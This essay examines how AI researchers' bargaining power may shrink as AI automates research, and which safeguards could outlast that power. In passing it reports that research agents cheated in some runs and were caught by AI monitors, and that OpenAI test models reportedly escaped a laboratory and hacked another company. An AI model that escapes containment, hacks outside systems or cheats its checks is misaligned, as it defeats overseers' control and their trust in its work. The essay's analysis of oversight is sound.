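# Turning AI employees' temporary leverage into lasting safeguards

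## Why AI researchers can make demands now, and why that may end

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Besides chips and capital, they all need people who know how to turn those resources into better models. Few people can do this, so employees have leverage. They can harm their employer by leaving, refusing work or speaking out. During 2026, employees have used this leverage to contest military contracts, political donations and the handling of safety.

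Much of their daily work, though, goes into AI systems that can do AI research. If those systems become good enough, the companies will need far fewer researchers and engineers, and the leverage will shrink or vanish. So it matters which safeguards staff win in the meantime, meaning rules, rights or bodies that constrain how an AI company behaves. A safeguard is durable if it would still bind the company after the staff who won it had become dispensable. Some safeguards would hold only while staff could credibly threaten to quit.

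### Who the staff are

The scarcest employees are the researchers who can make the best models more capable. In early 2025, a venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* repeated an AI technologist's remark that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and added that the number had grown since. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* quotes a headhunter who counts about 200 people in China able to lead large-scale pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. These figures are guesses by industry insiders and count slightly different things, but both put the group in the low hundreds at most.

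These researchers work alongside engineers who run the computing clusters, prepare data and build products. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, including sales, legal and office staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities, investigate incidents and work on alignment, the problem of getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Some of their members could do the first group's jobs, but most could not stop a product by refusing to work.

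### Three sources of leverage

Withholding work hurts an employer most when nobody else can do it. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, estimates that when a training run on tens of thousands of chips fails and has to restart, a few days of electricity and hardware depreciation can cost the employer tens of millions of yuan or more. Preventing one such failure justifies a very large salary, so elite researchers and the engineers who keep the clusters running have considerable leverage even individually. Other engineers need to act in large numbers. At Google DeepMind, where UK employees voted this year to unionise, some have talked of "research strikes". According to the writer Garrison Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, they would stop work that would significantly improve products such as the Gemini model, but keep making minor updates so that managers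 do not notice. Safety teams have the least leverage, because the company can still release a model if they stop work, unless the law or its own rules require their sign-off. Much of their influence depends on capabilities researchers who care about safety and might leave over it.

When a researcher moves to a rival, the employer loses their expertise and the competitor gains it. Researchers call the accumulated knowledge of model sizes, data mixtures and training tricks a "recipe", and 华尔街见闻 describes how people take recipes with them to other companies, sometimes sharing them as early as the job interview. Elite researchers hold most of this leverage, and experienced engineers hold some. It is a flawed way to win safeguards because, although the threat of leaving may frighten an employer, carrying it out strengthens another frontier developer that may not have promised any.

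Disclosing or criticising works differently, because it depends on access and credibility. An easily replaced tester on a safety team may know exactly which dangerous behaviour turned up before a release, while elite researchers have a larger audience. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes top researchers who argue with company strategy in public and keep their jobs. It also reports that when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and attacked the company's safety practices, several current colleagues endorsed his concerns. OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million political donation to a group that researchers had openly criticised. But there are limits. Around the same time, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

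### What staff cost, and how they move

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing give the clearest public view of what such a workforce costs. The company's employee bill was $1.7 billion in the third quarter, or $107,000 per worker per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). About $1.1 billion of that was stock (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*). Personnel costs were more than twice revenue in 2023 but 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

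Anthropic's revenue per employee reached $6.6 million over the year to September, slightly less than the chipmaker Nvidia's, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). This is a company-wide average, so it doesn't show how much money a particular resignation would cost, and much of the revenue must be spent on computing. Still, many safeguards cost almost no cash, and a company in this position has little reason to lose valuable employees over them.

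In early 2025, the Brookings commentary described standout AI researchers earning $5 million or more a year. Curi reports that bidding later that year pushed pay packages for the most elite into the hundreds of millions. A Meta spokesman disputed the most famous figure, a $100 million signing bonus from the company, saying that it lumped together several kinds of compensation. 宁 argues that such sums are a "bottleneck premium". Companies bid according to what they would lose if a competitor hired the person, so the premium goes to people who work on whatever most limits the production of models. When that bottleneck moves, the premium moves too, even if the person's ability has not changed.

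Researchers do change employers. In June, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng then left Thinking Machines, the start-up she co-founded, reportedly for OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes her new job as work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, by a count that 宁 cites. 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, repeats an estimate by the analysis firm SignalFire that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to join OpenAI.

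Rapid hiring can explain why the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers is only 0.8 years. The same data show the research pool growing by about 150% in a year, so at least three in five researchers must have joined during that year. The median would be under a year even if nobody had ever left, so it isn't evidence that researchers are restless.

Anthropic's listing in November could both strengthen and weaken employees' leverage. Many stood to become millionaires that day, and Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the prospect of departures. Employees who no longer need the salary can credibly threaten to resign, but they lose that leverage once they leave to rest or found a company. Staff who keep their shares also have a personal stake in the share price, which a costly safeguard might lower.

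The premium could also fall for reasons other than automation. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend over $700 billion this year on data centres and chips, and Amazon's capital spending is reportedly about to exceed its annual operating cash flow. If lenders or shareholders lose patience with this spending, companies will bid less for researchers.

### How much research AI can do

Automating research is the declared plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies the core of the business described in Anthropic's filing as "closing the loop", and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, highlights one measure of progress from the filing, Anthropic's internal use of its own model, Claude. Valued at list prices, that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, and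 in April its monthly value passed the monthly wage bill, excluding stock. Anthropic does not pay itself list prices, so this measures the volume of use and is only weak evidence of how much human work Claude displaced.

The most informative experimental evidence so far comes from a benchmark in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* tests how well models decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the last one, the part of research that many people expected to stay human longest. To separate this judgment from programming skill, the benchmark divides the work between two models. The model under test acts as the researcher and describes experiments in words. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. There are eight tasks, such as choosing training data or hardening a model against hostile prompts, and each attempt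 gets 40 hours on a single H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip.

Twenty-four human experts, many of them recently at leading laboratories, worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. The score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 chip-hours to reach a result and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it took 14 months to double.

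The same experiments contain reasons for caution. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of speed, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest humans began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while the model they were compared with rarely did. When the scoring method was hidden on four tasks, as it usually is in real research, the multipliers of the two models tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experimenters found no component that was new to the literature in 540 submissions by models, but the human submissions contained none either, so this result does not show that humans are more original.

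TasteVal provides the problem and requires experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers more of the work that safety teams do. It describes tests on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing results. For all ten faults, the winning method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

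Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them.

The comparison favoured the agents, because their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans submitted one idea and could not revise it. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that people choose or build the tests for a fault, agents search for remedies, and people refine what the agents find. For a safety team's staff, this means that devising remedies for faults they can already measure is losing its scarcity value faster than deciding what to measure.

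How much more is hard to say, but one study has tested judgment directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, the model Fable 5 agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and an estimated 77% for another human. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard for people to check, so an automated programme could produce convincing work with critical errors that neither humans nor agents notice.

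Safety researchers will not necessarily keep their leverage longest, because leverage depends on what the employer believes it would lose. A company that wrongly trusts its automated safety research because it has not detected the errors will see little reason to make concessions to the people who could have corrected them.

### Which leverage goes first

When an employee stops working, the employer loses roughly the value of their monthly work multiplied by the number of months it takes to replace them. Automation shortens that time, soonest for tasks with a clear specification and a quick test, because an agent can take those over without much supervision. The wider engineering staff would therefore lose the leverage that comes from withholding work before elite researchers do.

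The threat of moving to a rival should last somewhat longer, because a person who knows which training runs failed, and why, can save the rival the computing time its agents would need to find out. The rival will still pay less for labour, since it will have agents too. This knowledge will save less computing time as automated researchers improve, because an agent that needs less than half the compute of an expert to reach the same result can also reproduce other companies' secret recipes with less compute. Those recipes also become outdated quickly.

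The leverage that comes from disclosure will probably last longest, because employees don't have to be irreplaceable to disclose what they see. But automation leaves fewer people in a position to see what happens. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, so AI monitors read the code and decided what could proceed. The monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. In a laboratory that works this way, a human employee learns of misconduct mainly from what the monitors flag. The last few employees might know a great deal or very little, depending on what the company lets them see.

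### How long the leverage may last

Lovely argues that the power of AI workers is near its peak. In Lovely's account, they are currently irreplaceable in training more capable models, and without legislation their labour is one of the main ways to influence the industry. But their work is also helping to automate their own jobs. Once AI can do all of AI research, companies can replace their most expensive employees with chips, and those employees will lose their leverage before the rest of the workforce does. Lovely expects this to happen later than the end of 2026, the date some people in the field had predicted. Lovely also thinks staff can influence a Pentagon contract but probably cannot persuade their employers to stop automating research.

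The Brookings commentary, published a year or so earlier, predicted instead that the power of AI talent will only grow as the technology does. It focuses on the value of the work, which is rising, while Lovely focuses on how hard the workers are to replace. Both can be right for a time, but eventually how hard they are to replace matters more, because someone a company can replace in a day has no leverage, however valuable the work.

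Forecasts of when that happens differ by more than a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that progress on single-chip tasks carries over to full-scale research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

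Even if Erdil's 2040 date for full automation is right, many employees could lose their leverage years earlier, so staff should not assume they can bargain until then. Full automation means that AI does everything, but an engineer's leverage ends when AI does that engineer's part of the work.

A better reason for patience is that researchers may become scarcer before they become less scarce. When someone who used to direct a handful of engineers directs hundreds of agents, each decision matters far more. If AI makes experiments easy to run, choosing which problem to work on becomes the bottleneck, and TasteVal does not measure that choice. Hiring so far is consistent with this. Anthropic's headcount grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, even as its internal use of Claude rose sharply. A researcher who directs many agents might therefore do better to wait and ask for more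 later.

For most staff this would be a poor bet. The gains would go to the few whose work AI complements, and a company can try to satisfy those few one at a time. According to Axios, top researchers want computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own approach, as well as money. An employer can grant all of these without accepting any safeguard. The favourable phase could also be short. The multiplier on TasteVal rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 2.3 this autumn, and the human head start in Chen's study did not help the agents. Waiting is also riskier than acting early. A durable safeguard that staff win in 2027 still binds the company if automation arrives in 2040, but staff who plan to wait until 2040 and lose their leverage in 2029 can no longer demand one.

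Some researchers already believe that their window is closing, according to Axios, and the obvious response is to collect as much money as possible while it is open. Those who would rather spend part of their leverage on safeguards have several kinds to choose from:

- **Joint bargaining:** staff negotiate as a group, through a union or a shared pledge, so that the company cannot settle with each person separately.
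- **Contract terms:** the company gives up non-disparagement clauses, which forbid current or former employees to criticise it, and other terms that punish speech.
- **Whistleblower laws:** a statute forbids the employer to punish a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger.
- **Anonymous reporting channels:** an employee can warn the board or an outside body without giving a name.
- **Board seats:** employees elect some of the company's directors.
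- **Process commitments:** the company promises to follow a set procedure, such as an outside review before each release, whatever the decision turns out to be.

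## Why promises made under pressure get broken

Each of these safeguards has a downside for management. A company that agrees to an outside review before every release, for instance, accepts that a reviewer may delay a profitable model. It may agree because its researchers would otherwise leave. Once AI agents can do those researchers' work, the review is as much of a burden as before, but the company no longer has that reason to accept it. Management can make a promise sincerely and later find that breaking it has become the better choice if a competitor is two months ahead.

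A party under temporary pressure would like to make a binding promise, because that would end the pressure. But it has no way to bind itself, and the other side knows it. Economists call this a commitment problem. Two bodies of theory address it, one about elites who face revolt and the other about companies that invest abroad. Neither fits AI staff exactly, and the differences affect what staff should ask for.

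### Why elites gave away the vote

In the nineteenth century, Western elites extended the vote to people who would predictably use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as the solution to a commitment problem.

The model has a rich elite, which holds political power and sets taxes, and a poor majority, which cannot vote but can revolt. A revolution always succeeds and leaves the rich with nothing, but it also destroys wealth. In a quiet year it would destroy all of the country's wealth, so nobody revolts, while in a threatening year enough would survive to make revolt worthwhile. Each year has probability q of being threatening.

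Each year, everyone first sees whether the threat is present. The elite then decides whether to extend the vote and, if it does not, chooses a tax that pays for transfers to the population. Finally, the poor decide whether to revolt. The elite pays nothing in years without a threat, but when there is one it can offer transfers up to a ceiling, beyond which the rich would move their wealth into production that the state cannot tax. The poor know that these payments will stop when the threat passes and resume only if it returns.

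The value of the elite's offer to a poor person depends on whether transfers continue in years without a threat. Let T be the most a poor person can gain from transfers in one year, and let β, between 0 and 1, be the weight people give to next year's income relative to this year's. Transfers in every year would be worth T / (1 − β) in total. Transfers that come now, and later only in threatening years, are worth T × (1 − β(1 − q)) / (1 − β), where q is the chance that a later year is threatening.

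With made-up values of T = 10 and β = 0.9, the permanent stream is worth 100. The elite's promise is worth 91 if nine years in ten are threatening, but only 19 if one year in ten is. If a revolution would leave a poor person 50 better off than life without transfers, the larger promise prevents it, but the smaller one doesn't, even if the elite is sincere.

If the elite extends the vote, most voters are poor and set the tax at its ceiling even in quiet years, so the poor get the full 100. This costs the elite more than occasional transfers, so it extends the vote only when transfers would fail to prevent a revolution. The reform is credible because the poor will set next year's tax themselves and no longer have to trust the elite to do it.

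A group that can often threaten revolt is less likely to win formal power, because its strength makes ordinary promises to it believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century without real democracy. Men could vote there after 1870, but parliament could not appoint ministers. Britain and France, where labour movements were weaker, extended the franchise.

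AI staff resemble the weaker movements. A workforce that expects to stay strong can accept promises because it can punish each breach. Staff who expect to become dispensable face a q falling towards zero. At zero, the promise in the example is worth only this year's payment, 10 out of 100. These staff have more reason than the German socialists did to insist on a change in who decides.

People may remember broken promises, but the basic model leaves this out because everyone in it responds only to the current situation. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson let the poor threaten to revolt at the next opportunity if the elite stops paying in quiet years. This makes some additional promises credible, but when opportunities to revolt are rare enough, only giving the poor the vote prevents revolution. The threat also works only if there is a next opportunity, which AI staff may not get.

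Elites can also respond with repression, which Acemoglu (2026) adds to the model in *Political Economy of Institutions and Development*, a set of MIT lectures. If repression costs little, the elite uses it instead of making concessions, and the more the rich would lose under democracy, the more they are willing to spend on repression. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent is dismissing the organisers. The lectures also describe a middle zone, where revolution is only slightly more attractive than the best credible promise. There the elite grants reform in some threatening years and withholds it in others, because the hope of reform next time can be enough to keep the poor waiting. An AI company's managers might similarly keep staff waiting by leaving a board seat permanently under discussion.

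The historical evidence for the theory is disputed. The timing of reforms often fits. Riots in Hyde Park preceded Britain's reform of 1867, which enlarged the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and Sweden's conservatives gave way in 1918 amid mass protests. But Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread the statements by Earl Grey that they rely on for the reform of 1832, and points out other errors in their evidence. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, argues instead that many rulers let democracy in by mistake, without choosing to share power. The logic of the commitment problem does not depend on the 1832 case. But if Treisman is right about many of the cases, staff may sometimes win a strong safeguard because management has underestimated it.

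Unlike the revolutionaries in the model, who take over the country's wealth, AI researchers who resign take over nothing, and the company usually survives. Management therefore has less to fear than the elite in the model and will concede less.

Staff also find it harder to act together than revolutionaries do. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single actor because, they argue, revolutionaries can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who stays at home. Staff cannot exclude colleagues who kept quiet from the benefits of a safeguard, since a disaster it prevents is prevented for everyone, whether or not they risked their jobs for it.

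The most important difference is that the poor remain a majority after they get the vote, while employees may not remain numerous. If staff win formal power for "the employees" and the company then replaces most of them, the electorate shrinks to whoever management chooses to keep. Staff may therefore have to give some of the power they win to people outside the company.

### How elites recover what they gave up

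The 2000 model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back, but sometimes it can. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, and two years later new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men. A less visible danger is that the new rule remains law but stops mattering. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) shows how this can happen.

The model includes two kinds of power. De jure power comes from formal institutions, such as the right to vote. De facto power comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise, and a group can invest in it by lobbying, bribing officials, capturing political parties or using violence. The elite and the citizens compete every year. The elite's power depends on how much its members spend. The citizens' power depends partly on how well they happen to organise that year, which is random, and they get a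 fixed bonus if the country is a democracy. The stronger side chooses the economic rules and the next year's political system.

Only the elite spends money on this contest. It has few members, so each stands to gain a lot from winning, while a single citizen would gain too little to justify the cost. Each member of the elite keeps spending until one more dollar brings back just one dollar in expected gains. Democracy gives the citizens a bonus but doesn't otherwise change this calculation, so the elite spends enough extra to offset the bonus.

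If the bonus is η, each dollar buys φ units of power, and the elite has M members, each member spends an extra η / (φM) dollars. With a bonus of 20, one unit of power per dollar and ten members, that is $2 each. The elite then wins exactly as often as it did before the reform, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call invariance.

The offset is exact only under convenient assumptions, chiefly that money buys as much power in a democracy as it did before. If democracy makes such spending less effective, the elite recovers only part of what it lost. In the version of the model with an exact offset, a modest reform can also backfire. A somewhat larger bonus for the citizens makes the elite *more* likely to prevail, because the elite has more to lose from democracy and spends more to avoid it. Only a very large bonus can make spending against an existing democracy pointless, which allows democracy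 to last.

In an extension of the model, abolishing democracy is harder than influencing its policies. Democracy can then survive for a long time while the elite gets its preferred economic rules even more often than under the old regime. The authors call this captured democracy. Their main historical example is the American South after the Civil War, where formerly enslaved men received the vote. Landowners used intimidation, violence, restrictions on movement and eventually disenfranchisement to keep a plantation economy based on cheap labour. Effective reform took almost another century.

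An AI company can use gentler means to escape a promise. If it has to accept an outside audit, it can pick a friendly auditor, restrict what the auditor sees or lobby for a weaker legal definition of an audit. In September the New York assemblymember Alex Bores complained that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or block plans in Massachusetts and other states to make outside audits compulsory. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the complaint and OpenAI's reply that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Opposing a bill is different from weakening a rule already in force, but a company can use the same lobbyists for both.

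The 2008 model may understate what staff can achieve. Its citizens spend nothing on gaining political power because there are so many of them, and Acemoglu and Robinson note that the results could change significantly if citizens did not outnumber the elite. The scarcest AI researchers number in the hundreds, and many are rich. They could pay for a watchdog organisation or a lobbying effort that could outlast their jobs. But the model overstates the prospects of staff whom AI agents have replaced, because its citizens always have some chance of a lucky year in which they organise well and win, and these staff have none.

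Acemoglu and Robinson also describe two ways reform can work. One is the very large formal advantage described above. The other is to change several things at once, so that informal power achieves less or there is less to gain from winning. They contrast the South with England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and also led to the abolition of established privileges and trading monopolies. AI staff taking this approach would refuse a right to an outside review unless the reviewer also got access to the model and a budget that management cannot cut.

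### The obsolescing bargain

The elite in these models needed only peace from the poor, whereas AI staff have something the company wants, which makes them more like a foreign investor. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, trace the standard theory of bargaining between foreign investors and host governments to Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a mining company builds a mine, it can go elsewhere, so the host government offers low taxes and other favourable terms. Once the company has built the mine as promised, it cannot take it home. Bargaining power therefore shifts to the government, which can demand better terms, making the original bargain obsolete.

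Researchers who build automated researchers are in a similar position, because the company keeps what they have already contributed, including the trained models and the code. The forum post *ai safety has 12 months left* applies the point to safety teams and suggests that their talent may stay scarce for 12 to 18 months, not 24 to 36. This is one writer's guess, but that period is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law or reform a board.

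The analogy is weakest on hostages, because a researcher, unlike a mine, can leave and take years of knowledge along. Researchers lose bargaining power when a substitute arrives, which can happen even if they have contributed nothing to automation. Unvested shares are closer to a true hostage, because an employee who leaves before they vest loses them.

A government that cheats one mining company may get a reputation that frightens off the next, so it has some reason for restraint as long as it wants more investment. AI companies that compete for recruits have the same reason today. But a company that expects AI agents to do its future research does not need future researchers to trust it.

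Once foreign investors have put their money into a country, threatening to withdraw no longer gives them leverage over its government. Modern investment treaties partly solve this problem by letting investors hold the state accountable if it breaks its commitments, which replaces their lost leverage with an outside penalty. Staff at AI companies would need a contract, a statute or a company charter to provide a similar penalty.

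### A worked example

The size of that outside penalty matters, as a simple calculation shows. The numbers are an illustration and estimate nothing about a real company.

Suppose a company has promised its staff an outside review before each release, and would gain 100 in any year by breaking the promise. It keeps the promise as long as this gain is no more than the damage staff can do plus any outside penalty. Staff could do damage worth 150 in year 1, and automation halves that figure every year after. The table shows the total cost of a breach at three levels of outside penalty.

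| Year | No penalty | Penalty of 70 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150: keeps promise | 220: keeps promise | 250: keeps promise |
| 2 | 75: breaks promise | 145: keeps promise | 175: keeps promise |
| 3 | 37.5: breaks promise | 107.5: keeps promise | 137.5: keeps promise |
| 4 | 18.75: breaks promise | 88.75: breaks promise | 118.75: keeps promise |

Without a penalty, the company breaks its promise in year 2, even though staff can still do it serious harm then. A penalty of 70 delays the failure by two years. It also looks more effective than it is, because for three years nobody can tell whether the company is obeying the rule or just trying to keep its staff happy. Once the staff's contribution has fallen to nothing, the promise holds only if the penalty is at least 100.

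A fixed penalty can also become too small. If the gain from a breach rose to 120, even the penalty of 100 would fail to deter it in year 4, since the total loss from breaching would be 118.75. This could easily happen in AI, where a few weeks' lead may be worth more as models become more capable.

The calculation treats each year separately, so it leaves out the company's concern for its reputation. Customers, investors and governments may also punish a broken promise, and their displeasure should be added to the penalty. Unlike the staff's displeasure, it need not fade with automation. But they have to care about that particular promise, and a customer who wants the new model quickly may be glad if the company drops the review.

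### Five tests for a durable safeguard

The models and the example suggest five questions to ask about any safeguard before spending leverage on it.

1. **Who can enforce it?** The vote solved the problem in the 2000 model because it gave the decision to people who wanted the transfers. A promise that only management can enforce lasts as long as management wants it to. Handing enforcement to an outsider helps only if the outsider has a reason to act. If a company and its auditor are the only parties to a contract, for example, they can agree to ignore it and nobody else can object.

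2. **Who can amend it?** A company that can rewrite a rule has no need to break it, just as the French authorities of 1850 did not have to defy universal suffrage once they could restrict it. The safest arrangement requires the consent of someone who gains nothing from weakening the rule. Statutes put amendment beyond the company's direct control, although the company can still lobby the legislature. Definitions need the same protection, because a review "before each major release" means little if management decides which releases are major.

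3. **Will the enforcers learn of a breach?** A court cannot punish what nobody reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90% of the cases it examined, the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault. Since the study looked only at whistleblowing, it cannot show how much wrongdoing comes to light in other ways. Still, it suggests that a rule may lose its main source of information as the workforce shrinks. Inspections, or records that go to the enforcer automatically, would make up some of the loss.

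4. **Does the penalty exceed the gain?** What counts is the penalty that the company expects, after allowing for the chance of escaping it. A fine of 200 that a company has an even chance of avoiding is worth 100, just enough in the example. If fewer employees are left to notice breaches and the chance of punishment falls to a quarter, the same fine is worth 50. An order that blocks the release may work better than a fine, because it takes away the gain itself and so keeps pace as the gain grows.

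5. **Does it need staff to remain indispensable?** To find out, one can put the other four questions again on the assumption that the company could replace every researcher tomorrow. A promise backed by a strike threat fails at once. A law that protects employees who report danger may pass, even though it still needs employees, because a court can protect a tester whom the company could replace in an afternoon. It fails only when nobody who could see the danger is left to report it.

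## How staff act together, and what it has won them

A company can often satisfy star researchers one at a time without accepting any safeguard. Google did something like this in 2017, after DeepMind's founders grew worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away. Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed, according to a New York Times account that Lovely quotes.

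A joint demand is harder to buy off than an individual one. But even a hundred employees whom the company could not easily replace won't necessarily act together, because each person who speaks out bears the risk individually while everyone shares the benefit. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. Dismissed staff also forfeit unvested shares, and a costly safeguard may lower the value of everyone else's shares.

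Colleagues may also want different things. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes some researchers who trust that people will always be able to control the models, and others who want all new training to stop. At DeepMind's London office, organisers care most about military uses. One of them says in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) that Americans in the field worry more about existential risk from AI than about military contracts. Demanding a fair procedure might unite these groups better than demanding a particular outcome, since people who disagree about whether a model is safe can still agree that an outsider should check.

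### A pledge that takes effect only when enough people sign

Staff who agree on an aim still face the problem of who acts first. Suppose a team has ten researchers, and the company will accept an outside review if at least six of them refuse to work on the next model. Each researcher values the review at 30, in arbitrary units. If fewer than six refuse, there is no review, and each one who refused loses 50 in pay and prospects. If six or more refuse, the company cannot risk punishing them.

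A researcher considering going first guesses there is a 40% chance that at least five colleagues will follow. The expected gain is 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 50 = −18, so the researcher keeps quiet. The other nine do the same, even though all ten want the review. Going first would be worthwhile only if the chance of enough colleagues following were above 62.5%.

A conditional pledge removes the loss from that sum when too few people sign. Each researcher gives a signed promise to a trusted outsider, such as a lawyer or a union official, who keeps the names secret until six people have signed. If fewer than six sign by the deadline, the outsider destroys the list. With the same 40% chance of success, signing is now worth 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 0 = 12. Everyone on the team can do this calculation and so has reason to expect more colleagues to sign, which raises the chance of success further. Economists call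 this an assurance contract. Some crowdfunding sites use the same rule, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

The pledge removes the risk of going first, but people may still prefer to let others sign. Suppose six signatures are needed, and each signer loses 5 even when the demand succeeds, because managers remember who signed. If five colleagues have signed, the sixth signer gets 25 instead of nothing. If six have signed, a seventh signer also gets 25, but someone who stays out gets 30. Requiring all ten colleagues to sign would make every signature decisive, but it would also let a single hold-out block the demand. Organisers therefore do best with a threshold only a little below the number of colleagues they expect to support the demand.

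Thirty signatures from the people who run the largest training runs may worry management more than 500 from across the company, so a pledge could require a minimum number from particular teams before it takes effect. It should name a specific act and a date, since a company can easily ignore an opinion. Leaks are the main danger, because if management sees the list early, the signers are as exposed as if they had gone first.

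Even after the pledge takes effect, signers can accept a private offer and go back to work. The pledge works only while employees have leverage, so the demand should be for something management can bind itself to quickly, before the group breaks up. The closest precedent involved a demand of this kind. *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) describes how hundreds of OpenAI employees backed the ousted chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The company reinstated him within days.

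### What the 2026 campaigns changed

Staff who signed this year's letters made requests without threatening any action. In February, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a letter opposing the Pentagon's use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Later, over 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. By early May, Google, OpenAI and five other companies had nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon put their AI to "any lawful use" in classified work.

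Staff had more success in 2019, when Google did not renew its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon after employees objected, though the data company Palantir took over the work. Seven companies now supply the Pentagon on the same terms, so one company's staff have even less power to deny it the technology. Anthropic refused a deal without guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the refusal to employees, so the case is weak evidence that staff overruled management. However, Curi reports that researchers complicated the company's later efforts to reach an agreement.

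In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "pacing the frontier" petition, the largest joint action of the year. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, but made no direct demands of their employers. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company. OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's cofounders were among the signatories, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), and both companies welcomed the petition.

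A petition that senior managers also sign is little evidence of what staff could force them to do, but it can still help with coordination. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who had left the company, wrote beside his signature that the letter helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, and that laboratories should start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Each signer now knows that the others are worried, and knows that they all know this, which is useful to anyone planning a conditional pledge. As for the request itself, Wright reported in November that President Trump had called talk of a slowdown a hoax and that OpenAI and Anthropic were still training more powerful systems.

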